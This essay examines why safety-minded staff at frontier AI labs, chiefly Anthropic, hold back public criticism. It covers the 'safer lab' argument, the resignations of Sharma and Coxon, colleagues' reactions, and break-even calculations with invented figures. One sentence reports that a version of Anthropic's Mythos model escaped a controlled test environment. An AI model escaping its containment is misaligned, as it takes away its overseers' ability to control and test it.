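# Mission loyalty and the reluctance to criticize an AI lab seen as the safer developer

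## The safer-lab premise and the case for holding back

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, and Anthropic (which makes Claude). Some of the people who work at these companies think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and took the job partly to prevent one. They are well placed to see what their employers get wrong, yet some of them say little about it in public. One reason they give is that their own lab is more careful than its rivals, so the world is better off if it stays at the front. This belief is the safer-lab premise, and people most often apply it to Anthropic.

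The fear appears sincere, and senior staff share it. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend). He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more worried. Both run safety teams, so they aren't a representative sample of the company. But a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers across the field, which Nolan also cites, found that the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5 percent.

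### Why people who fear AI help to build it

Part of the answer, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), is that safety researchers need frontier models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also have to see how a method's behavior changes as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably take experiments on them. On this argument, somebody who cares about safety has to own such models. In the same document, the company acknowledged that work done in the name of safety might speed up the dangers it was meant to prevent. It called this a balancing act and said it planned to commit publicly to safety standards that it would have to meet before building more capable models.

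The other part is about who else would be building. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains why he left a grant-making organization, where he had spent years writing about AI risk, to help design Claude's character. He thinks the AI landscape would be worse without Anthropic. A frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders mostly can't, such as studying alarming behavior in the newest models and sharing the results, or backing regulation with the authority of a company that regulation would bind. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, but he is wary of any story in which it does them even when they would seriously damage its business.

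### How the role of responsible developer moved

OpenAI began with the same thought about a different company, Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails from the two men's lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. Google already owned DeepMind, and Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The Decoder reads the emails as showing that this worry drove him from the start. In an email two years later, which OpenAI has published, he was still judging OpenAI by whether it could be a counterweight to Google, and he thought the odds were small.

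The founders did plan for safety. They set OpenAI up as a non-profit, and Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. They were also sure of themselves. On launch day Musk told the staff that bigger organizations outgunned them but they had "right on our side".

In 2021 seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei did not get on. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) describes the new company's conviction that leading on safety meant building its own advanced models.

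By late 2026 Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees and a stock market listing. It had also loosened its best-known safety promise, which was to delay development that might be dangerous. That promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules on which safeguards it needs before it trains or releases more capable models, since 2023. In February 2026 the company said it would no longer delay such development if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) described this as one of the most dramatic policy shifts in the industry. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". This is hearsay about unnamed people, but it shows that some of those who might be expected to hold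 the safer-lab premise dispute it.

The role of safer lab has passed from one company to another once, because insiders stopped believing in the company that held it. An employee can join a lab when the premise is true and keep acting on it after it has become false. The courts have not settled whether that happened at OpenAI. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 without ruling on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

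### The race to the top

Anthropic uses the term "race to the top" for the way a careful lab is supposed to make its rivals more careful. The lab shows that it can build AI responsibly and still succeed commercially. Customers, governments and recruits then expect the same of everyone, so other developers have to match it. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists this among the company's values, as an effort to make developers compete to build the safest and most secure systems.

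In October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, restated the strategy in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply. Amodei wrote that the forces behind a race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company practicing them is at the frontier. If a lab moves its rivals only by being among the leaders, then losing customers or recruits hurts safety as well as the business, and an employee who cares only about safety has a reason to care about market position. Calvin's complaints about Anthropic included a cruder version of the same idea, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that issue better.

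Amodei's evidence that the race to the top works is a list of real sacrifices Anthropic has made, including its support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, and its strict filters against help with biological weapons. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but much weaker evidence that rivals follow. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's, and that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. The same essay credits Anthropic with never having claimed, as far as its author knows, that the race would be enough.

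### Voice, exit and the audience for criticism

Employees who think their lab is going wrong can complain in the hope of changing it, or they can leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit. Either can be private or public, and criticism made to colleagues and managers may have exactly the same content as criticism made to outsiders. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that when the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, one employee told colleagues in a group chat that they had all been saying it already: "It’s just public-facing now." The case for holding back is mostly about the audience, so someone who accepts it can still complain to managers as often as they like.

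### The argument in four premises

The parts of the argument turn up scattered through staff essays and company statements, seldom all in one place. Put together at its most careful, it runs like this:

1. One lab is more careful than its rivals.
2. That lab's position (how near the frontier it is, how much money it has, how seriously governments and other developers take it) affects how AI turns out.
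3. Public criticism from the lab's own staff does at least one of three kinds of harm: (a) it weakens the lab's position; (b) it helps the lab's opponents, whether competitors or people who oppose regulation; (c) it costs the critic influence inside the lab.
4. The harm is greater than the good the criticism does.

Therefore safety-minded staff at that lab should keep their criticism out of public view.

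Premise 1 compares labs with one another, which people on both sides tend to forget. Carlsmith puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that, and that no developer has an adequate plan. He still feels better about working at Anthropic than he would at some of its competitors, which is consistent with those views. A list of Anthropic's failings, however long, doesn't refute premise 1 until somebody compares it with a list of OpenAI's or Google's. A lab can satisfy premise 1 and still be far from safe enough.

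Premise 2 is harder to assess because it depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Carlsmith acknowledges this difficulty in his comparison of the world with and without Anthropic, which requires imagining what all of its present staff would be doing instead. Some of them would be doing safety work elsewhere. Anthropic has argued that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, calls this sort of reasoning circular and unfalsifiable. That seems too harsh, since one can at least ask how far apart the labs are. Amodei wrote in a November 2026 essay that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. With gaps that small, a lab could lose its lead after a modest setback, but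 a lead of a few months doesn't allow much time for safety work either. Amodei announced in the same essay that he was delaying the first stage of training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He evidently thinks the company's position can survive a delay of that size.

The February change to the Responsible Scaling Policy further complicates premise 2. If Anthropic will hold back dangerous development only when it has a significant lead, its caution depends partly on its rank, and a loyal employee can argue that protecting its position helps keep it cautious. A critic can reply that Anthropic fits premise 1 less well than it seemed to if it stops being careful when a rival catches up.

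The three branches of premise 3 can fail independently. Branch (c) doesn't apply to a researcher who has already resigned, because she has no inside influence left to lose, though what she publishes may still hurt the company. Criticism that applies equally to every frontier lab should leave the careful one roughly where it was in the ranking, which greatly weakens (a). Branch (b) depends on what the critic says. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that he was frightening people to get rules that suit the company. Albergotti (2025) quotes the charge in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* but did not believe it. An employee who wrote that Anthropic's safety work was for show would give Sacks evidence, but one who wrote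 that the staff are frightened and the safeguards too thin would contradict him.

The branches also depend on the earlier premises to different degrees, and only (a) needs both. Branch (c) doesn't need premise 1, since a worried employee at the most reckless lab could also tell himself that he does more good by staying where he can influence decisions, and perhaps with better reason. Carlsmith knows people who he thinks are right to work at institutions he trusts less than Anthropic. Refuting the safer-lab premise would therefore leave part of the case for silence standing.

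Premise 4 is where the argument is most exposed. Write H_a, H_b and H_c for the expected harm by each route, and G for the expected good. Silence follows only if

H_a + H_b + H_c > G

and premise 3 shows no more than that something on the left is above zero. It is tempting to close the gap by pointing to the stakes: if human survival is in question, surely even a small harm to the safer lab is too much. But the stakes are on both sides. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that having the careful lab in front lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that a critical essay makes it 1 percent less likely to stay there. H_a is then one in ten thousand. Now suppose the essay has a one-in-fifty chance of getting the lab to repair a flaw, and that the repair is worth half a percentage point. G is also one in ten thousand. Doubling the badness of the catastrophe doubles both. What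 settles the matter is how fragile the lab's position is and how likely it is to respond to criticism, and these are ordinary empirical questions.

### Other reasons for keeping quiet

Employees also stay quiet for reasons unrelated to which lab is safest. Some are bound by contracts. Until the practice came to light in 2024, OpenAI made departing staff choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement and losing their vested equity, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic also once had secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since dropped. Others fear for their careers, which is why the letter's 13 signatories asked the companies to promise not to retaliate. Employees who own shares lose money if criticism hurts the company, and some employees simply agree with their employer and have no criticism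 to withhold. The motive at issue here is the belief that speaking would make AI go worse. It could keep an employee quiet even if they had signed nothing restrictive, owned no stock, could easily find another job and thought the company was making a serious mistake. Hardly anyone at a frontier lab fits that description. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, an employee there can have both the mission and the share price as reasons to stay quiet, and may not know which one is motivating them.

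## What lab staff have said, in private and in public

Hardly anyone at a frontier lab has publicly explained their reluctance to criticize it in public. Most of what outsiders know about this reluctance comes from people who overcame it, usually as they were leaving. Two people who left Anthropic in 2026 made public statements that were widely noticed. The one who had worked there longer and held the more senior post said much less.

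### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from its formation in early 2025. According to Landymore in *Doom and Gloom*, Sharma's work there included studying why chatbots flatter their users, building defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and writing one of the first safety cases (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). On 9 February 2026 he posted his resignation letter, which he had also shared with colleagues, on the social network X. He wrote that the world was "in peril".

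The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes the best-known passage about Anthropic, in which Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He had seen this in himself, in society, and in the organization, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". In that passage he did not explain what the pressures were, who applied them or whether anyone gave in to them.

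Journalists supplied the missing details in different ways. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) attributed the pressures to the safety team in particular. The Decoder took the passage as a sign that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, and listed compromises such as taking money from authoritarian regimes and working with the US Department of Defense. The quoted passage mentions none of these. Landymore found the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, the letter had four footnotes, a poem at the end, and considerable praise for Anthropic before the warning.

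Sharma was leaving to study poetry and devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech", Frankie Elliott reported for the British broadcaster LBC. His letter is weak evidence of reluctance to criticize Anthropic, because outsiders don't know whether he was holding anything back. The phrase may hint that he hadn't been able to speak courageously there, but the letter would fit equally well if he had no particular complaint, had one but felt bound by confidentiality, or simply wished his old colleagues well.

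### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's statement was much blunter. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was quitting, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, only the last four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote.

He thought the two companies were failing for different reasons. Calcalist, an Israeli business paper, quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly", so they thought they had to build the technology themselves despite the risk. This is the safer-lab premise. He had worked among people who held it and had concluded that it was driving the race. He added that executives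 and senior researchers may sound measured in public while expressing greater fear in private.

His criticism of Anthropic was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he never claimed the safety work was fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure the labs were under, and he objected to private companies making such decisions alone. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he said in an interview the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

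By November his language was harsher. Speaking at Stanford University, he said that frontier labs "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees don't leave en masse, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined protesters outside its headquarters. He accused the company of planning to start on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build their own successors, as early as the following year. He told the news agency AFP that the company should refuse to do so, in an interview carried in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The public record doesn't show whether he had come to think worse of the labs since leaving or was now freer to say what he already thought.

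Coxon had only four months to learn how a company of thousands handles internal disagreement, and his job was to make models more capable rather than safer. But he had worked at both companies and could compare them firsthand, and several former colleagues backed parts of his account within a day.

### Agreement from people who stayed

Hubinger, the alignment lead whose estimate of the danger was above 10 percent, began his post by saying that Coxon "is correct here". Newport quotes the rest in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

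Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He thought researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can nudge them toward better behavior. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

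It is remarkable for employees to publish such things about their own work a couple of months before a stock market listing, and these posts are evidence against the claim that Anthropic's staff are afraid to speak. But they contain very little criticism of Anthropic. Marks wrote about AI developers in general. Hubinger said it was correct that people building AI believe it could kill everyone, which is different from Coxon's claim that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. His remark about the missing plan does concern his employer, but he coupled it with a defense. In a separate comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that he thinks Anthropic is "very good" and told readers to bear in mind that he works there. Benton's two words come closest to endorsing Coxon's whole charge.

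These employees warned the public about AI and even admitted that their own lab had no solution, but none of them said that a particular decision by Anthropic's leaders was wrong. If mission loyalty restrains staff at Anthropic, it probably keeps them from making that kind of specific criticism.

Messages that staff wrote to one another are better evidence of a gap between private and public speech. Isaac and Conger, in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, report that The New York Times saw a group chat in which an Anthropic employee remarked that they had all been saying the same as Coxon. Another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and added, "That's a good thing." Neither was writing for a reporter, which makes the messages more credible than an interview. They show that some employees already shared Coxon's concerns, had discussed them with colleagues,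 and were glad when somebody made them public. They don't show how many people felt this way, or why they had kept it to the chat. It is also unclear whether "what we've all been saying" was that AI is dangerous or that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

The longer text of the report in The Irish Times draws on a dozen employees across several companies, who described encrypted chats and private dinners about the risks. The only person in it who explains the earlier quiet is an outsider, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation. He said that people had been very scared of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". That is a fear for one's own reputation rather than a wish to protect a careful lab, and it could affect staff anywhere. Within days of Coxon's post, Julie Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind had also published their worries under their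 own names.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, calls Coxon the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people who have been hiding an opinion voice it once they see others doing so. Lichtenberg raises a less flattering possibility, the availability cascade described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Members of the group chat say they held the view before it became popular, which supports Mowshowitz's reading for Anthropic's staff, though it may not apply to the wider public.

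### What happened to those who spoke

Coxon gave up a lot of money by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees' stock doesn't start to vest, or become theirs to keep, until they have stayed six. Most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires when the company listed in November, according to AFP's French report on Boursorama, *Dingue de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). He still held OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money". After people mocked him for keeping them, he promised to give their value to AI safety organizations.

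At Stanford, he said he wasn't sure leaving had been right, and that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research. He didn't rule out going back to a lab. He evidently doesn't believe the industry has blacklisted him, though no lab has publicly offered him a job.

No reprisal against Hubinger, Marks or Benton has come to light. The Next Web noted that Anthropic had issued no corporate response to the resignation. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Hubinger quoted the essay and wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) still described Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment lead in late November. This is encouraging, but all three are safety researchers, two of them lead teams,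 and their chief executive was soon making a similar argument. Their experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a junior engineer who publicly attacked one of Amodei's decisions.

The posts drew reactions outside the company. Newport, a computer scientist, treated them as a kind of boast, called a proposed boycott of Anthropic and OpenAI "a good start", and suggested that Congress should act next. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

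The evidence from OpenAI is less clear. David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, resigned in the autumn and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI felt forced to fire three of its safety researchers in the same week. Without knowing the reasons for those dismissals, we can't tell whether they were punishment for speaking out.

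Lab employees have made sharper complaints to a journalist anonymously, and few of them will make such complaints under their own names. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers and other employees told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. These complaints are about leaders and their motives, a subject Hubinger and Marks had avoided. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been clear that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Mills doesn't separate the complaints by company, so we can't tell from them whether Anthropic's staff are more or less discontented than OpenAI's.

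### Has Anthropic escaped criticism?

In her report on Coxon's resignation for Fortune, Nolan remarked that Anthropic had "largely avoided these rebukes", and that most public criticism by departing researchers had been aimed at OpenAI. Lichtenberg, writing for the same magazine a day later, listed the most notable earlier exits:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in May 2023.
- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024.
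- Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026.

That is two for OpenAI and one each for Google and Anthropic, too few for much of a comparison, though Robinson's resignation has since added to OpenAI's total. (Lichtenberg also counts the July 2026 open letter on pacing AI development, but staff of several labs signed it.) The contrast is stronger in what people wrote. Leike made a definite charge against his employer, accusing OpenAI of letting safety take "a backseat to shiny products", while Sharma's remark about pressures is much milder. Nolan's remark therefore holds up if it is taken to be about the sharpness of the criticism as much as the quantity.

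Lists like these also depend on how much attention each criticism received. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, against 6.1 million for Leike's and roughly 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, saying that by September the public had turned against data centers and was ready to hear bad news about AI. If a former employee of either company had published a careful criticism in 2025 that only a few hundred people read, it probably wouldn't appear on anyone's list.

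Hinton left Google specifically so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, according to Lichtenberg. He is one of very few people to have said that working for an AI developer limited what he could say, although Google is not the company people usually call the safer lab.

### Why there might be less of it

The number of people who criticize a company publicly under their own names is roughly

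N × p × q

where N is the number who have worked there, p is the share of them with a serious criticism, and q is the share of those who publish it. Counting Sharma and Coxon as Anthropic's public critics gives two. One would expect two if 50 people had a serious criticism and 4 percent of them published it. One would also expect two if 1,000 people had a serious criticism and 0.2 percent published. (Both pairs of figures are invented.) A short list of critics is compatible with a contented workforce and with a large number of people keeping quiet.

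A low p would mean that Anthropic gives its staff less to complain about. Coxon's statement that he had not seen it compromise safety supports this, as does Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic has put considerable effort into its safety culture and that OpenAI's problems "run deeper". Mowshowitz still considers Anthropic's culture insufficient, and staff had plenty to object to in 2026. According to The Next Web, Anthropic abandoned a safety commitment in February, and a version of its Mythos model escaped from a controlled test environment in April.

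Anthropic is younger than OpenAI, so fewer people have had time to join it, lose faith in it and leave. The age difference may explain less than it seems to. Anthropic was about five years old when Sharma resigned, whereas OpenAI was more than eight when Leike and Sutskever did. But OpenAI had already lost Anthropic's founders by the time it was about five.

The other explanations concern q. Contracts do restrict what people publish. In November Coxon named a chart from Anthropic's investor presentation as an important factor in his resignation. The chart shows how much more efficient the company's training has become, but its vertical axis has no numbers. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) reports that he wished he could discuss the absolute figures but said he would not break his confidentiality agreement. The agreement evidently kept him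 from giving facts, but he still wrote that the company was irresponsible. Contracts like this can make criticism vague without preventing it. They also don't explain the difference between the labs well, because OpenAI's exit terms were notoriously strict when Leike criticized it.

Share value is a plausible motive for staying quiet at both companies, and the approaching listing must have strengthened it at Anthropic. Yet Hubinger and Marks published their warnings before the listing. A cynic would answer that talk of godlike AI raises the share price. Coxon was aware of this suspicion and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If money kept people quiet, named criticism should become more common as staff sell their shares, but the listing is too recent to tell whether this is happening.

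In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin claims that dozens of people who work on making Anthropic's models more capable would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He says they do it at Anthropic because they think it is good for the company to be at the frontier. Samin is a harsh critic of Anthropic and doesn't show how he arrived at "dozens", but his claim agrees with what Coxon wrote about his colleagues' reasons.

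Anthropic's hiring may also select for commitment to the mission. Some applicants say interviewers asked whether they would accept a collapse in the stock's value, while others remember a more general question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. One applicant wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that he had said he would not be happy with the stock at zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) quotes the post and adds that, according to two former employees, the question is a recent addition. Such a filter may not produce silence, since people who would sacrifice their shares for safety won't be quieted by a threat to them. They might still stay quiet if persuaded that speaking would damage the mission.

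Loyalty explains better than the other motives why staff who speak of extinction under their own names say so little about their employer's particular mistakes. It also explains why people who leave OpenAI might be blunter than those who leave Anthropic. If they believe Anthropic is safer, those leaving OpenAI can criticize their former employer without harming the lab they prefer, while those leaving Anthropic can't. But a low p would produce much the same pattern, since people who think well of a company have less to criticize.

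Two comparisons would help to separate them. Reporters or researchers could collect anonymous complaints and sort them by company, to see whether Anthropic's staff complain as much as OpenAI's when nobody can identify them. If they do, the shortage of named critics comes from q. One could then look at former employees who have sold their shares and have no contract restricting what they say, because loyalty might still hold them back but money and contracts should not.

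### Surveys and interviews

No published survey or interview study appears to have asked staff at frontier labs why they withhold public criticism. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the closest evidence, a survey of AI workers by a firm called Movchan Agency. In it, 82 percent of respondents said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54 percent said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

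These figures have little bearing on mission loyalty. "AI workers" is a far wider group than frontier lab staff. The question combined safety with accuracy, so an engineer who let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count as having kept quiet. It was also about internal meetings, where most of the arguments for holding back criticism don't apply. The most serious problem is that the question specified professional risk as the motive, so someone who felt no such risk but kept quiet to protect a careful lab would have had to answer no. The survey is some evidence that fear and money keep people quiet at work, but it doesn't show how many stay quiet out of loyalty.

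Palisade Research, a non-profit, has filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had published 12 when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the series. The interviewers asked people why they stay at these companies, which is close to asking why they keep quiet. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

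Only one of the 12, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic. He has left, and he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Palisade acknowledges that the group isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and safety team members are overrepresented.

A bigger sample would not fully solve this, because silence leaves no record and anyone willing to explain their silence on camera has already partly broken it. An anonymous survey could reach people whom a film crew can't, but many of them wouldn't reply. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the risks in December 2024, 1,489 people responded, about one in ten of those it approached. Lab employees who have signed confidentiality agreements would probably be harder to persuade. Those who withhold criticism for the sake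 of the lab would have another reason not to respond, because a published finding that many of Anthropic's staff are hiding criticisms of it would be bad publicity for the company.

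## The fear of weakening the safer lab

An employee who keeps quiet to avoid weakening Anthropic assumes that the company's position among AI developers makes a catastrophe less likely. Carlsmith and Amodei have both published arguments for something close to this, but neither concludes that staff should keep quiet.

### Why the lab's position might matter

When Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, he compared the world with and without the company. The useful things it is unusually likely to do seemed to him to outweigh its part in heating up the race, speeding up progress and deploying risky systems, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. Among the arguments that Anthropic does net harm, he includes that it has drawn much of the field's safety talent into one company. He adds that this concentration is one reason why imagining the world without Anthropic might mislead.

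He also thinks that Anthropic's technical views about the danger are unusually credible because it leads the industry, and that it should therefore be careful about how often it warns of it. An employee could infer that anything that lowers the company's standing will make its next warning less credible.

But the comparison overstates the harm an employee's essay could do, because no essay is going to make Anthropic disappear. At most, it could plausibly push the company from first place to second, and anyone who thinks this matters much has to explain why rank is important.

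In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how one lab's responsible practices can spread to its competitors. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and customers or the media sometimes push them in the same direction. The leading company can have more influence on the others, but Amodei notes the drawback that being ahead "accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that this race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

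The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" conflicts with that footnote. According to Calvin's list of complaints, Anthropic made the remark after the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, describes the accord as a document with no legal weight in which the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies endorsed outside auditors. The list, as Mowshowitz reproduces it, gives neither the speaker nor the surrounding words, so the remark may have been careless. The occasion was odd in any case, because the accord recommended the same controls to every company regardless of rank. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, prefers the footnote's view that a lab can race to the top from second place or from joint first.

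Carlsmith and Amodei both leave room for criticism. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he could write freely about AI without its approval, except about his own work there. Amodei told Calvin that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size weren't "harshly criticized basically every day". An employee who stays silent because of their arguments has to add another, perhaps that the lab's lead is narrow, that a rival who took it would set a worse example for everyone else, and that the critic couldn't restore it afterwards. This worry is reasonable, and one can put numbers on it.

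### A break-even calculation

Suppose the only harm a piece of criticism can do is to the lab's position. Silence is then the better choice only if

L × D > B

where L is the chance that the criticism hands the lead to a rival, D is the extra risk of catastrophe if that happens, and B is the risk that the criticism removes by getting the lab to correct something.

The inputs in the rest of this calculation are invented, except the few credited to Amodei or Anthropic. Suppose a rival taking over would raise the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 14 percent, so D is 4 percentage points. Suppose also that the criticism has a 2 percent chance of getting the lab to repair a flaw, and that the repair would lower the risk by 2 points. B, the expected benefit of the criticism, is then 0.04 points. Silence is the better choice only if L, the chance that the criticism lets the rival take over,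 exceeds 0.04 ÷ 4, or 1 percent.

A 1 percent chance that one person's essay changes who leads the AI industry is less far-fetched than it sounds if the race is close. Suppose that when it matters most, Anthropic is equally likely to be anywhere from 90 days ahead of its nearest rival to 90 days behind. (Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.) A delay of d days would then make Anthropic lose the lead with probability d/180, so 1.8 days is enough to reach 1 percent. Over a year, 1.8 days is about half a percent of the company's working time. In a company of 5,000 people, that is the work of 25 people for a year, or of far fewer if they are the researchers who are hardest to replace.

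Coxon's resignation is the nearest thing to a test of whether one employee's criticism would make Anthropic lose 25 people, because no other employee's criticism of the company had a comparable audience. No wave of departures has come to light since. He also criticized OpenAI, so the gap between the two labs may not have changed much. Criticism from an employee with a few thousand readers would probably set the company back by much less than 1.8 days.

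Amodei's decision to delay the start of training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks shows that he doesn't think the company should put protecting its lead above everything else. In the same toy model, a 42-day delay gives Anthropic a 23 percent chance of losing the lead, which at D = 4 adds 0.93 points of risk. The actual increase may be far smaller, because rivals might slow down too and training that starts later may not finish later. Still, he must either have expected a substantial gain in safety or think the lead is worth less than 4 points.

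The result is very sensitive to the size of the repair. Two points is a great deal of risk for one correction to remove. If the repair is worth a tenth of a point, B falls to 0.002 points and the break-even L to 0.05 percent, which is about two hours of delay. That is a real argument for keeping minor complaints out of the newspapers. It is weaker than it looks, though, because minor complaints also drive away fewer recruits. If f is the chance of a repair and s is what the repair is worth, then B = f × s and the condition becomes

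L / f > s / D

If fixing the flaw is worth 2 points and keeping the lab's lead is worth 4, criticism does more harm than good only when the chance that it makes the lab lose its lead is more than half the chance that it gets the flaw fixed. A bigger audience tends to raise both chances, so the effects partly cancel out.

The next table keeps D at 4 points and the repair at 2, and varies only the chance of getting it.

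| Critic (invented figures) | Chance of the repair | B, in points | Break-even L | Delay that would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer, general warning | 0.2% | 0.004 | 0.1% | about 4 hours |
| Employee with a specific complaint | 2% | 0.04 | 1% | 1.8 days |
| Senior figure | 10% | 0.2 | 5% | 9 days |
| Leaked proof of a flaw | 20% | 0.4 | 10% | 18 days |

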